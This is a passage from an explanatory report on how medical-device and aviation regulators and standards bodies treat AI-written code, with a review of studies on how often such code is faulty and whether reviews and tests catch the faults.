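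NHS England is reviewing both standards. It held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025, whose participants wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and thought the current means of enforcing them were inadequate. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses and its proposed approach before revising the standards, so the 2018 versions still apply.

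The consultation had 41 questions for manufacturers and users. One is about whether the guidance should extend to "AI-enabled technology", but none is about code that AI wrote. Extending the guidance in this way would not necessarily cover a conventional dose calculator that a coding agent wrote. Respondents could propose missing requirements in a free-text box, and some may have suggested an authorship record.

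The safety officer is the most useful part of the English system, because a named person has to think about how a tool could hurt someone. The officer must currently be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, nurse or social worker. They might well expose the faulty query by asking what happens when a patient has no family doctor, but they are much less likely to spot the wrong `JOIN` by reading the code. If a clerk had an agent write the query, there may be no programmer to ask about it.

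The government is also working on separate rules for AI. In October 2026 it accepted all 44 recommendations of an independent commission on the use of AI in healthcare, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The chatbot is central to that subject, but the clerk's query is marginal at best.

### The European Union

Article 5(5) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, lets a hospital make and use its own devices without following most of the rules for manufacturers. The exemption covers software that meets the definition of a medical device, such as a dose calculator. An interface that only moves data would generally not meet that definition, so the regulation would not apply to it.

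Hospitals must satisfy several conditions, which the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) sets out. The group represents the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. A hospital must:

- meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, including risk management
- work under an appropriate quality management system
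- show that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance
- keep the device within its own legal entity and not make it on an industrial scale
- document the design, the manufacturing process and the device's performance, and give authorities information on request
- publish a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets the requirements
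- review experience from clinical use and correct any problems.

These duties are serious on paper. The safety requirements include developing software according to the state of the art, with verification and validation, which gives an authority grounds to ask for something close to IEC 62304. Under the guidance, a device made purely for financial reasons does not qualify. A hospital would therefore break the rule if it had a coding agent copy a commercial dose calculator just to save the licence fee, and coding agents make such copying much easier. Apps that patients use at home don't qualify either.

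The weakness is that nobody outside the hospital has to check any of this before staff use the device. Team-NB's *When would a notified body be involved in relation to in-house devices* confirms that notified bodies, the organizations that assess many devices before sale in the EU, do not assess in-house devices. The hospital judges its own compliance and publishes its declaration, which an authority may question later. The guidance does not mention AI authorship. An inspector could reasonably argue that a coding agent is part of the "manufacturing process" that the hospital must document, but a hospital could describe that process in general terms without listing which functions the agent wrote.

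The European Commission proposed relaxing these conditions in December 2025. The proposal would remove both the ban on supplying other health institutions and the requirement that no equivalent device exists, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz adds that transfers would have to be in the interest of public health, and that hospitals would have to give the authorities less information. In June 2026 the member states broadly welcomed the proposal but needed more work to agree a position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. An automated legislative tracker, BILL's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*, still listed it at first reading in mid-November, so the existing conditions continue to apply.

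### The same calculator, sold or home-made

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a coding agent to write a program that calculates an infusion rate from the weight in a patient's record. The checks on that program are very different from those on a program a company sells to do the same thing.

| | Sold in the EU as a device | Built by an EU hospital | Built by an English hospital | Built by a US hospital |
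|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review before use | Notified body | None | None | Usually none |
| Main rules | Whole device regulation | Safety requirements and the Article 5(5) conditions | DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Depends on whether an exclusion applies |
| Who accepts the risk | Manufacturer, subject to the notified body's review | Hospital | Clinical safety officer and hospital | Hospital |
| Record of which code AI wrote | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

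The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would cover a wider range of health software, but it would have little effect on pharmacists who don't know about it.

There is a good case for leniency towards hospital-built tools. A fault in a hospital's own calculator can harm fewer patients than a fault in a commercial one, because only that hospital uses it. The pharmacist knows things that a distant vendor may not, such as that her hospital's record stores weights in pounds. She can also correct a mistake the same afternoon. VA staff, by contrast, depended on Cerner to fix the unknown queue and could not generate their own list of the orders in it until March 2022, nearly 17 months after launch. And if the rules required a full class C file for every spreadsheet, hospitals would build fewer of them and staff would go back to doing the sums by hand, which is also risky.

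Coding agents weaken each part of this case. The pharmacist used to understand her spreadsheet because she had typed the formulas. She still knows the ward, but she may not be able to read the agent's program and check whether it uses what she knows. She can fix the program quickly only after someone notices that it is wrong, and the QRISK2 errors show how long that can take when wrong answers look normal. A mistake in a home-made script may never be recorded in an incident database.

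Small scale is the strongest argument, but it needs qualification. One EU legal entity can include several hospitals, so "in-house" can already mean a whole hospital group, and the Commission's proposal would allow tools to be used more widely still. The number of tools matters too. The time it took to write software used to limit how much of it a hospital had to maintain. If a hospital now builds 21 tools a year instead of two, it will have about ten times as many faults to find even if each tool is as safe as before, probably with the same safety officer.

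Leniency is reasonable where a failure would be obvious and do little damage, as with a script that formats the staff rota. It is much harder to defend for a tool that can lose an order or drop a patient from a list without anyone noticing. Some checks on such tools take little effort and don't require anyone to read the code. A nightly comparison of the orders doctors signed with the orders departments received would probably have exposed the VA's queue on its first day. The radiology clerk could count the patients who need a follow-up before and after the query adds their doctors, and would see the number fall from 40 to 37. But someone has to think of such a check, and none of the rules described here clearly requires one for a clerk's query.

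## How are regulators and standards bodies adapting to AI-written code?

Regulators and standards bodies are publishing many new documents about AI in medicine and aviation. Nearly all of them cover AI inside a product, such as a chatbot that advises patients or a model that reads lung scans, rather than AI that writes a product's ordinary code. Titles don't always show which kind a document covers, and commentators sometimes report news about one as if it were about the other.

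### The second edition of IEC 62304 is still a draft

The second edition of IEC 62304 is the most important revision for medical device makers. As of December 2026 it is still a draft, and the final text may not come out until 2029.

This is the committee's second attempt. An earlier draft, IEC's *Health software* (2021), never became a standard. In Jama Software's *[Webinar Recap] IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, who has helped write the standard since 2013, says the first attempt stalled because the main parties could not agree. A short design specification from that attempt now guides the new project. The working group sent out a first committee draft in early 2025 and received about 1,500 comments.

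Several firms told manufacturers to expect the second edition of IEC 62304 in August 2026. Chen (2026), in *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, still gave that date in May, and Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* specified 12 August. In a later version, Critical Software moved its estimate to late 2026 or early 2027, and said that the final-draft stage had begun in May and that the text would barely change.

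That seems inconsistent with the committee's progress. Serbia's standards institute publishes the project record for IEC's *Health software*, which shows the revision at the committee-draft stage, well before the final draft. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that a second committee draft was due within weeks. It expected no final draft before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029, a little later than the IEC's forecast of October 2028. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated on 22 October, still describes a draft. Critical Software may have relied on an old project schedule.

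### Two levels instead of three classes

The draft replaces classes A, B and C with two *process rigour levels*. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II combines B and C. *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* (Kaestner and Furlong) says software would qualify for level I if it were very unlikely to contribute to harm, or if the harm would be negligible. The exact wording may change. Safeguards outside the software would still count, so a pump maker could argue that a nurse's check makes an overdose very unlikely and assign its AI-written rate calculation to level I.

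The draft would also require manufacturers to assume that their software contains defects, though they could argue that a defect is unlikely to cause a failure. If they couldn't quantify that likelihood, they would have to assume the highest. For example, a company that sells its pump only to hospitals that record weights in kilograms could reasonably argue that a mistake in handling pounds would rarely matter. But a company can make this argument only if its engineers know what the code does with each input. If a coding agent wrote the code and nobody has read it, an auditor should insist that the company assume the highest likelihood of failure.

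Makers of class B software would face the biggest change. *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (Mannion, 2025) points out that their software would effectively move up to class C. Chen expects them to need a detailed design, which only class C software needs now. More AI-written code would then need a detailed design, the hardest record to produce honestly with a coding agent. This change might not survive in full, though. The Johner Institute reports that the German committee has discussed letting manufacturers use their development plans to bring back something like the old B and C classes.

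Kaestner and Furlong list several ways the draft would make requirements stricter. At both levels, manufacturers would have to document their verification methods, the software's architecture, and how independent the verification was. At level II, they would also have to do a static code review, which examines the code without running it.

There is no sign that the committee had coding agents in mind, but both the independence record and the static review, which can catch unrequested lines that tests miss, would be useful for AI-written code. However, a manufacturer might give the static review to a second language model. Recording how independent a review was also doesn't make it independent. If a manufacturer wrote that one agent had reviewed another's work, the record would alert the auditor, who would still have to decide whether that was independent enough.

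The design specification, as the Johner Institute quotes it, gives pair programming as an example of the least rigorous method of design review. Pair programming normally means two people writing code together at one screen, but some vendors market coding assistants as "AI pair programmers". The committee should make clear whether both members of the pair have to be human.

### How much AI is in the draft?

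Accounts conflict on how much the draft covers AI. Chen describes a full life cycle for AI, with an annex of guidance and a new clause, 5.1.15, that requires a plan for data, training, monitoring and bias. Jama Software's summary of Kaestner's talk stresses that AI will not be a significant part of the standard, by design.

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis and timing. Mannion, who read the first committee draft in March 2025, counted one three-page AI requirement and a seven-page annex, which a reader could describe as a life cycle or as a small addition. The committee then seems to have cut this material back. According to a July 2026 report by VDE, a German engineering association that co-sponsors the national committee, the latest working draft keeps the AI material only in an informative annex, with no new mandatory requirements. The VDE report is cited here second-hand, through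 IntuitionLabs, and the next committee draft could change the material again.

The dispute hardly matters for AI-written code, because every version of the AI material is about AI inside the product. The IEC's draft scope, which Britain's national standards body published for comment, makes this fairly clear. It includes health software that contains AI, mentions the training data such software needs, and leaves the validation of an AI model's emergent behaviour to other standards. It also excludes the validation of software tools used to design medical devices, such as computer-aided design programs. A coding agent fits that exclusion at least as well. If the final standard keeps this text, a pump maker would not have to validate its coding agent under IEC 62304, though the code itself would have to meet every requirement for its level.

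Kaestner explains that a new rule on "supporting items" would require manufacturers to control whatever they need to recreate the software, which might include the compiler and the test tools. The rule would probably not cover an AI agent that wrote the code if the manufacturer has saved the source code, because it can rebuild the program without the agent. The rule would cover the agent if a team kept only its prompts and generated the code afresh for each release. That team would have to preserve the exact model, which few suppliers would let it do.

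The draft's wider scope includes hospital information systems and electronic health records, even when they are not medical devices. But it applies to manufacturers, and after release it covers only software maintenance. It excludes configuration, integration with other systems and clinical use. Much of what hospital staff add to a purchased health record system, including order sets and alert rules, would probably count as configuration. The standard might therefore require a vendor to review its AI-written code more carefully, but it would not cover the clerk's AI-written query.

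Other new medical documents also cover AI in the product. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), published in June as ISO/TS 24971-2, gives guidance on the risks of machine learning in devices. It covers topics such as biased data and retraining, and ISO says it does not change the existing risk-management requirements. Germany sought comments from July to September on a draft of IEC 63450, published as DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An even narrower draft, IEC 63524, published as DIN's *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025), sets out performance tests for software that analyses lung images, but a model that writes the code around that software would have no test standard of its own.

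### EASA's test for AI tools

The clearest recent official statement on AI development tools comes from aviation. EASA (2026) gave Asia-Pacific aviation authorities a short paper on its approach to AI at a September 2026 meeting in Kuala Lumpur. Most of the paper is about AI that assists pilots and air traffic controllers, but one paragraph is about AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work.

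Under EASA's proposal, such a tool may not need qualification if people have "fully and independently verified" its output. If a company relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

For the ground spoiler code, this leads to much the same results as the existing rule for tools under DO-178C and DO-330. A coding agent probably wouldn't need to be qualified if engineers fully checked its code, but a model that replaced the human reviewer would.

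EASA's test differs from that rule in two ways, the first of which is scope. An approved organisation could be an airline or maintenance company as well as an aircraft maker, so the test could cover a model that drafts a maintenance schedule.

The other difference is the word "independently", which EASA does not define. It could mean independent of the tool, in which case any engineer could do the check, or independent of the person who used the tool. DO-178C doesn't require the second kind of independence for level C software, so the engineer who prompted the agent may also review the code and write the tests. On the stricter reading, a project that worked this way would lose its exemption and would have to either qualify the agent or find a second engineer, which would be much cheaper. EASA should say whether it intends the stricter reading, which would close a gap.

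"Fully" is also ambiguous. It presumably means that the company has met all the verification objectives for the software's level, since nobody could show that the checks had found every error. Tests that meet those objectives can still miss an error as simple as a missing pair of brackets.

The paper has no legal force. EASA describes it as a contribution to international exchange and asked the conference only to note its work and keep cooperating. The paper recommends that authorities begin by finding out where companies already use AI in safety-related activities. An authority that did so would presumably ask about coding agents, and might get better figures on AI-written airborne code than anyone has now.

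### The concept paper and the coming aviation standard

EASA's main guidance on AI is its Concept Paper, so a tool test with lasting influence would most naturally appear there. EASA published Proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026, took comments until 12 August, and still called it a proposed issue in September.

When EASA (2026) announced the draft, it highlighted reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent, but did not mention development tools. ELISA, a project on using the Linux operating system in safety-critical products, cited Issue 3 in June 2026 workshop slides about the near future of AI-based tools, which suggests that the draft may cover them. The citation is not enough to show that the draft contains the same test as the conference paper, and any such text would still be a proposal.

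EASA's framework for classifying AI suits coding agents poorly. It sorts AI into levels by its relationship with the human end user, such as a pilot or air traffic controller. The levels range from software that processes information in the background to software that acts with little or no human involvement. A coding agent may resemble the highest level because it can work for hours without human input, but it does this work long before the flight. The resulting program may be ordinary code that contains no AI and therefore has no level.

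The industry groups EUROCAE and SAE are also preparing a joint certification standard for AI in aviation, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. According to ELISA's slides, publication is planned for the end of 2026. The groups began with a 2021 statement of concerns about AI in aeronautical safety-related systems, and the standard appears to cover the same subject. An aircraft maker could use it for a neural network that recognises runways from camera images. It would have little bearing on conventional spoiler code that a language model wrote, which would still fall under DO-178C. EASA's rulemaking proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, is also about AI that people use in operation.

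### Updating the DO-178C documents

DO-178C accommodates new methods through supplements. Its committee wrote supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods to adapt the main text to techniques that the original objectives did not fit well. A supplement on generative AI could, for example, set conditions for using a language model as a reviewer or require engineers to settle the low-level requirements before an agent writes any code.

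A proposal for a supplement would probably come from the Forum for Aeronautical Software. According to RTCA, if the forum agrees that a supplement is needed, its managers take the idea to RTCA, EUROCAE, the FAA and EASA, which can discuss setting up a new committee. None of the forum's public papers has AI in its title. The closest in subject are on agile methods and "alternative development approaches", and the paper on those approaches answered questions from drone makers. The papers are numbered from 1000 to 1055, but more than half of those numbers have no public paper. Some of the missing papers may be drafts that members are still discussing, and one could be about coding agents.

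The committee plans some changes. EUROCAE's *Report on plans for deliverables and future work* (December 2025) proposes a list of documents in the DO-178C family to update now and describes how the forum will monitor the rest. EUROCAE's summary of the report does not mention AI. Previous supplements came years after companies had begun using the techniques they covered, so a slow start would be normal. But companies are adopting coding agents much faster than they adopted object-oriented programming.

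### The FAA's position

The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is mostly about AI inside aircraft, but it has a short passage on using AI to develop them. The FAA acknowledges that its existing rules were not written with this use in mind, but considers them general enough to apply. It warns that AI-generated content may be inaccurate or entirely false, and holds companies responsible for their products and their proof of compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

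For the spoilers, this means the aircraft maker is responsible for a missing pair of brackets whether an engineer or a model left them out. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't help a company decide how much extra checking AI-written code needs, if any.

Another FAA principle, which could turn out to matter more, is that companies should treat AI as an algorithm or a computer and never as a human. The agency's example is that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because only people and companies can be accountable. The same reasoning should apply to software development, although the FAA does not draw this conclusion itself. A model that reviews code would then be a tool, which may need qualification, and a company couldn't present it as the second engineer on a project that needs an independent reviewer.

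### A cross-industry specification on AI tools

The most direct official work on AI as a development tool is a cross-industry draft technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the third part closed on 11 April 2026.

The scope of the ISO/IEC specification distinguishes three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against a system containing AI, and AI that people use to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The third includes a coding agent that writes a pump's rate calculation and a model that writes the tests. The specification follows a technical report, TR 5469, which ISO/IEC published under the same title in January 2024. That report's scope also included AI used to design and develop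 safety functions, but did not mention verification. Adding verification makes sense because a model that checks code can mask errors made by the model that wrote it.

ELISA's slides single out the draft's Annex C, on how to classify and qualify AI tools. IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems, already classifies ordinary tools by the damage they could do. Its most serious class is for tools whose output can end up in the running program, which would include a coding agent. The next is for tools that could fail to reveal a fault, which would include a model that writes tests. Qualifying AI tools is harder than classifying them because nobody can specify their behaviour in full, a problem that also arises under DO-330. The annex will be valuable if it explains what evidence could qualify such a tool.

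A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and neither the FDA nor the FAA would have to accept this one. A pump maker could still cite it to an auditor as evidence of good practice. It might have more influence if industry-specific standards adopted it, but there is little sign of that yet. A new companion to IEC 61508 still refers to the 2010 edition of that standard's software requirements (DIN, 2026). It is unclear whether the next revisions of IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart, ISO 26262, will address coding agents. The car industry's AI document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), is titled *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which suggests that it is concerned with AI in the vehicle.

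### Counting the documents

The table lists 15 official documents and drafts from 2024 to 2026. It leaves out general software rules, such as DO-178C and the current edition of IEC 62304, which apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

| Date | Document | Status in December 2026 | AI in the product, including AI advice | AI that writes or checks code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | ISO/IEC, TR 5469 | Published report | Yes | Yes |
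| 2024 | FAA roadmap | Published plan | Yes | Short passage |
| November 2025 | EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Yes | No |
| December 2025 | IEC 63524, lung-image software | Draft | Yes | No |
| January 2026 | FDA guidance on decision-support software | In use | Yes, with other software | No |
| February 2026 | FDA guidance on production and quality-system software | In use | No | AI tools in general, with no example about coding |
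| April 2026 | ISO/IEC, TS 22440 | Draft | Yes | Yes, with an annex on tools |
| June 2026 | ISO, TS 24971-2 | Published guidance | Yes | No |
| June 2026 | EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft | Yes | Possibly |
| June 2026 | NHS England consultation on DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Closed, no decision yet | One question | No |
| July 2026 | IEC 63450, testing of AI devices | Draft | Yes | No |
| July 2026 | IEC 62304, second edition | Draft | Yes, in an annex | Covers the code, excludes validation of design tools |
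| August 2026 | FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices | Open question, no legal force | Yes | No |
| September 2026 | EASA conference paper | Information only | Yes | One paragraph |
| End of 2026 (planned) | ED-324/ARP6983 | In preparation | Yes | Apparently not |

Fourteen of the 15 documents deal with AI in a product. Four clearly deal with AI as a development tool: the ISO/IEC report, its draft successor, the FAA roadmap, and the EASA conference paper. These four also cover AI in products, but none of them is binding on manufacturers or specific to medicine.

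These totals are a poor measure of oversight. A different selection of documents would change them, and the table counts one paragraph from EASA the same as a three-part specification. More importantly, existing rules already apply to all of a pump's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A country could therefore inspect AI-written code closely without having any document about it. Publishing ten documents on chatbots also wouldn't ensure that most chatbots were reviewed.

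The imbalance also has a good technical reason. The FAA explains that engineers can normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement, but can't do this for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands of learned weights. AI in a product therefore needs new methods. Standards bodies had less reason to write something new for AI-written code, because a reviewer can still read, trace and test the spoiler code like any other C code.

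The count shows where the committees have put their effort and how little official help manufacturers get with problems peculiar to AI-written code. A pump company will find no clear answer in the general standards on whether a second model counts as an independent reviewer, or whether any engineer has to understand the code before release. No document in the table clearly requires an authorship record. A page of guidance on those points would help manufacturers more than several further standards on AI in general. How urgently they need this guidance depends on how many faults coding agents introduce and how many of those faults existing checks already catch.

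## How often is AI-written code wrong, and do reviews and tests catch it?

Coding agents now usually write code that does what the user asked for, but they leave security holes in much of it. Whether they make more mistakes than human programmers is less clear, and most studies of real projects suggest that they don't. A *hazardous defect* is a fault in released software that can lead to injury when triggered. None of the studies below counts hazardous defects in certified devices or aircraft. The evidence comes mainly from web services, open-source projects and programming exercises, so a pump maker can't use it to estimate how often an agent would get the rate calculation dangerously wrong.

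### Code that works but isn't secure

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real security flaws in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. For each flaw, they removed the code that had contained it and asked an agent to write that code again from a description of what it should do, with no mention of security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and attacked it to see whether the old flaw had come back.

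The six models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack on only 25.1%. Adding one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code raised that rate from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol but barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These figures are of little use for comparing AI with people, because no human programmers took the test. Every task is also based on code in which an earlier programmer had already made the mistake, so the original code would have scored zero.

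The models did best on memory safety, where the protection is a local check, such as checking that a program doesn't read past the end of a list. They almost never succeeded where the protection depended on a policy that the description left out, such as which data to keep from which users. Many safety requirements are of this second kind. A good coding model will probably check for division by zero without being asked, but it couldn't learn from the code that some hospitals record weights in pounds.

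An agent's own tests don't necessarily catch the faults in its code. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports uploaded files. It wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a fault in the handling of damaged files, and ended with 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the contents of an uploaded file could determine which objects the program created, a well-known security vulnerability. A reviewer who saw only the test record would have had good reason to trust the code.

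*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents wrote less secure C and C++ when the surrounding code was insecure. Device makers keep code in use for many years, so an agent that adds a function to an old pump program may copy its security flaws.

### Are human programmers any better?

Early comparisons favoured human-written code, at least on security. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) examined more than 500,000 Python and Java samples. Code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder was simpler and more repetitive than human code but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. Those models are well behind current ones.

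AI-written code looks better in studies of real projects. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 pull requests by coding agents with 2,275 by people, all accepted into popular Python projects by November 2025. They searched for later changes described with words such as "bug" or "fix", then traced the repaired lines back to the change that introduced them. The agents' pull requests led to later repairs about as often as people's, or slightly less often.

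*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a larger difference in the same direction. When a person fixed a bug, the previous change to that file came from Claude Code a third as often as its share of all changes would predict. The previous change also came from two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, much less often than their shares would predict.

These findings should be read with caution. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are easier to get right. Their comparison also covers only accepted changes, and the projects had rejected about 23% of the agents' pull requests. The other study counts only fixes by people, so it misses agents' mistakes that developers had an agent repair. Most importantly, both methods count only faults that somebody has found, so they would miss one that stays hidden until a particular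 patient's weight is given in pounds. The studies are still decent evidence against the idea that AI-written code is full of ordinary bugs by human standards.

Most of the problems that automated tools find in AI-written code are minor. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), 89.3% of the issues that AI-written changes introduced were "code smells", signs of poor style or design that may not cause a failure. One of the paper's examples is overly broad error handling. This is untidy in a web archive but could be dangerous in a pump, because code that catches every error and carries on can hide a failed sensor.

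Agents also correct some mistakes before anyone else sees them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the session records of a project written entirely by Claude. In 15 of 105 instances of writing code, the agent introduced an error and corrected it before saving the change to the project's history. Four of those errors were in the program itself, eight were in the tests, and in the other three the agent had changed the program correctly but not updated the tests. This is one small project, and there is no comparable figure for human programmers, because the mistakes people fix before saving leave no record. But the errors involving tests show that tests need checking too.

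### Code for cars and aircraft

Safety-critical projects often follow the MISRA rules, which ban constructs in C and C++ that are ambiguous or easy to get wrong. In June 2025, Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots for C++ code that calculates checksums, numbers that reveal whether data has changed in transit. The prompt required full compliance with MISRA C++. None of them achieved it:

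| Chatbot | Rule violations | Did the code compile? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The totals make the problem look worse than it is. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of sample data. Only one violation of a mandatory rule was in the checksum calculations themselves, and ChatGPT corrected it when Umer pointed it out. The study also used one prompt and chatbots from early 2025, which could not run a rule checker on their own work and correct the violations it reported, as a coding agent can.

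No one seems to have published a repeat of Umer's test with current models. The closest is a small trial in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), in which two models wrote C code for vehicle software modules. All the reported code compiled, but one result failed because a checker found violations of mandatory MISRA rules. The human-written version of that module also had violations when the checker included the shared files the module depended on.

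Following MISRA doesn't make code safe. A rate calculation that doesn't convert pounds can still obey every rule. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) makes a similar point about general coding benchmarks. A test of the source code alone can't show whether a device's software is correct, because that depends on how the software behaves with real sensors, motors, timing limits and safety interlocks.

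In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had AI models write an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The code had to pass automated checks and unit tests before driving a simulated car. They report that the method can produce code that meets their safety requirements. This shows that the method can work for one function in simulation, but not how often such code is wrong.

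### One company doubles its output

The best evidence on what happens after code is checked comes from a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

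The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Reverts are a weak measure of safety, so the extra code may be less safe than the old even though it looked as good by that measure. Developers revert a change when someone notices a problem and traces it to that change, which usually happens soon after release or not at all. They may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The English heart-risk calculator gave some wrong scores for about seven years, and a revert count would not have revealed the problem during that time.

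The number of reverts can also grow while their share of changes stays flat or falls. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the company was undoing more changes than before even though the share fell. They call their quality measures short-term proxies that miss defects and incidents, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

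The company's pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

A company that makes airliner software can't drop human review in this way without violating its own plans, but it can give each reviewer twice as much to read. An approval without comment meets the documentation requirements even if the reviewer spent only a minute on the code.

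### How well do reviewers find the faults?

There seems to be no published experiment comparing how many faults people find in AI-written and human-written code. One would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant the same faults in functions written by people and by models, hide who wrote each function, and count how many faults experienced engineers find in a fixed time.

The available evidence is about whether people review the code at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects by AI developers and other organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the study adjusted for who the contributors were, so it may reflect the habits of people who use agents heavily.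 *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

When people at the customer-support company did review AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same developer. This suggests they were paying attention, but not that they caught more errors. AI-written code may be harder to review because it tends to look tidy. Reviewers often slow down when they see clumsy code, but a model can write a wrong formula with sensible names and a clear comment above it.

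AI reviewers are easier to test, because researchers can run them repeatedly on the same fault. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) first planted five textbook errors, such as stopping a loop one step early. Claude found all of them every time. He then showed four AI reviewers code that was wrong only because it broke a rule in a particular industry, without telling them the rule. The table shows how often each reviewer found each error in five attempts.

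| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of hospital diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel program swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Claude reviewed the code five times, and each time it gave the swapped figures as the correct rule and approved the code. Tests based on the real rules caught every error, but whoever wrote them knew where the errors were, so the comparison with Claude's reviews is unfair.

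Five errors are far too few to establish a detection rate, and Zietsman presents the results only as a hint. The pattern is plausible, though, because a reviewer, human or AI, can't recognize a breach of a rule it doesn't know. Adding a second AI reviewer doesn't help if it lacks the same knowledge. A human engineer at an aircraft company would probably have looked up the fuel rule or known whom to ask.

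### When the code and the tests share a mistake

In a *common-mode failure*, several safeguards or products fail from one shared cause. Suppose a pump's requirement is "Calculate the rate from the weight in the hospital record", with no unit given. A model writes code that divides every weight by 2.2, on the assumption that American hospitals record pounds. The same model then writes a test based on the same assumption, which expects 5.24 mL/h for a weight of 154, so the code passes.

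At a hospital that records kilograms, the pump now calculates the dose for a 70 kg patient as if they weighed about 32 kg, and runs at 2.38 mL/h, less than half the right rate. This underdose could be just as dangerous as the earlier overdose for a patient who needs the drug to maintain blood pressure.

Having a different author write the test works less well than one might hope, even when the authors are people. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million random tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

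Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed a screening of 200 tests. When those 48 were then run on a million inputs, 27 made no mistakes, an impressive result for such an intricate specification. But the others tended to fail together. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures had been independent.

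Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. The circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they don't. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

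The screening was never likely to catch it. A large group of the faulty programs failed on the same inputs, about 420 in a million. The chance that 200 random tests include at least one of those inputs is

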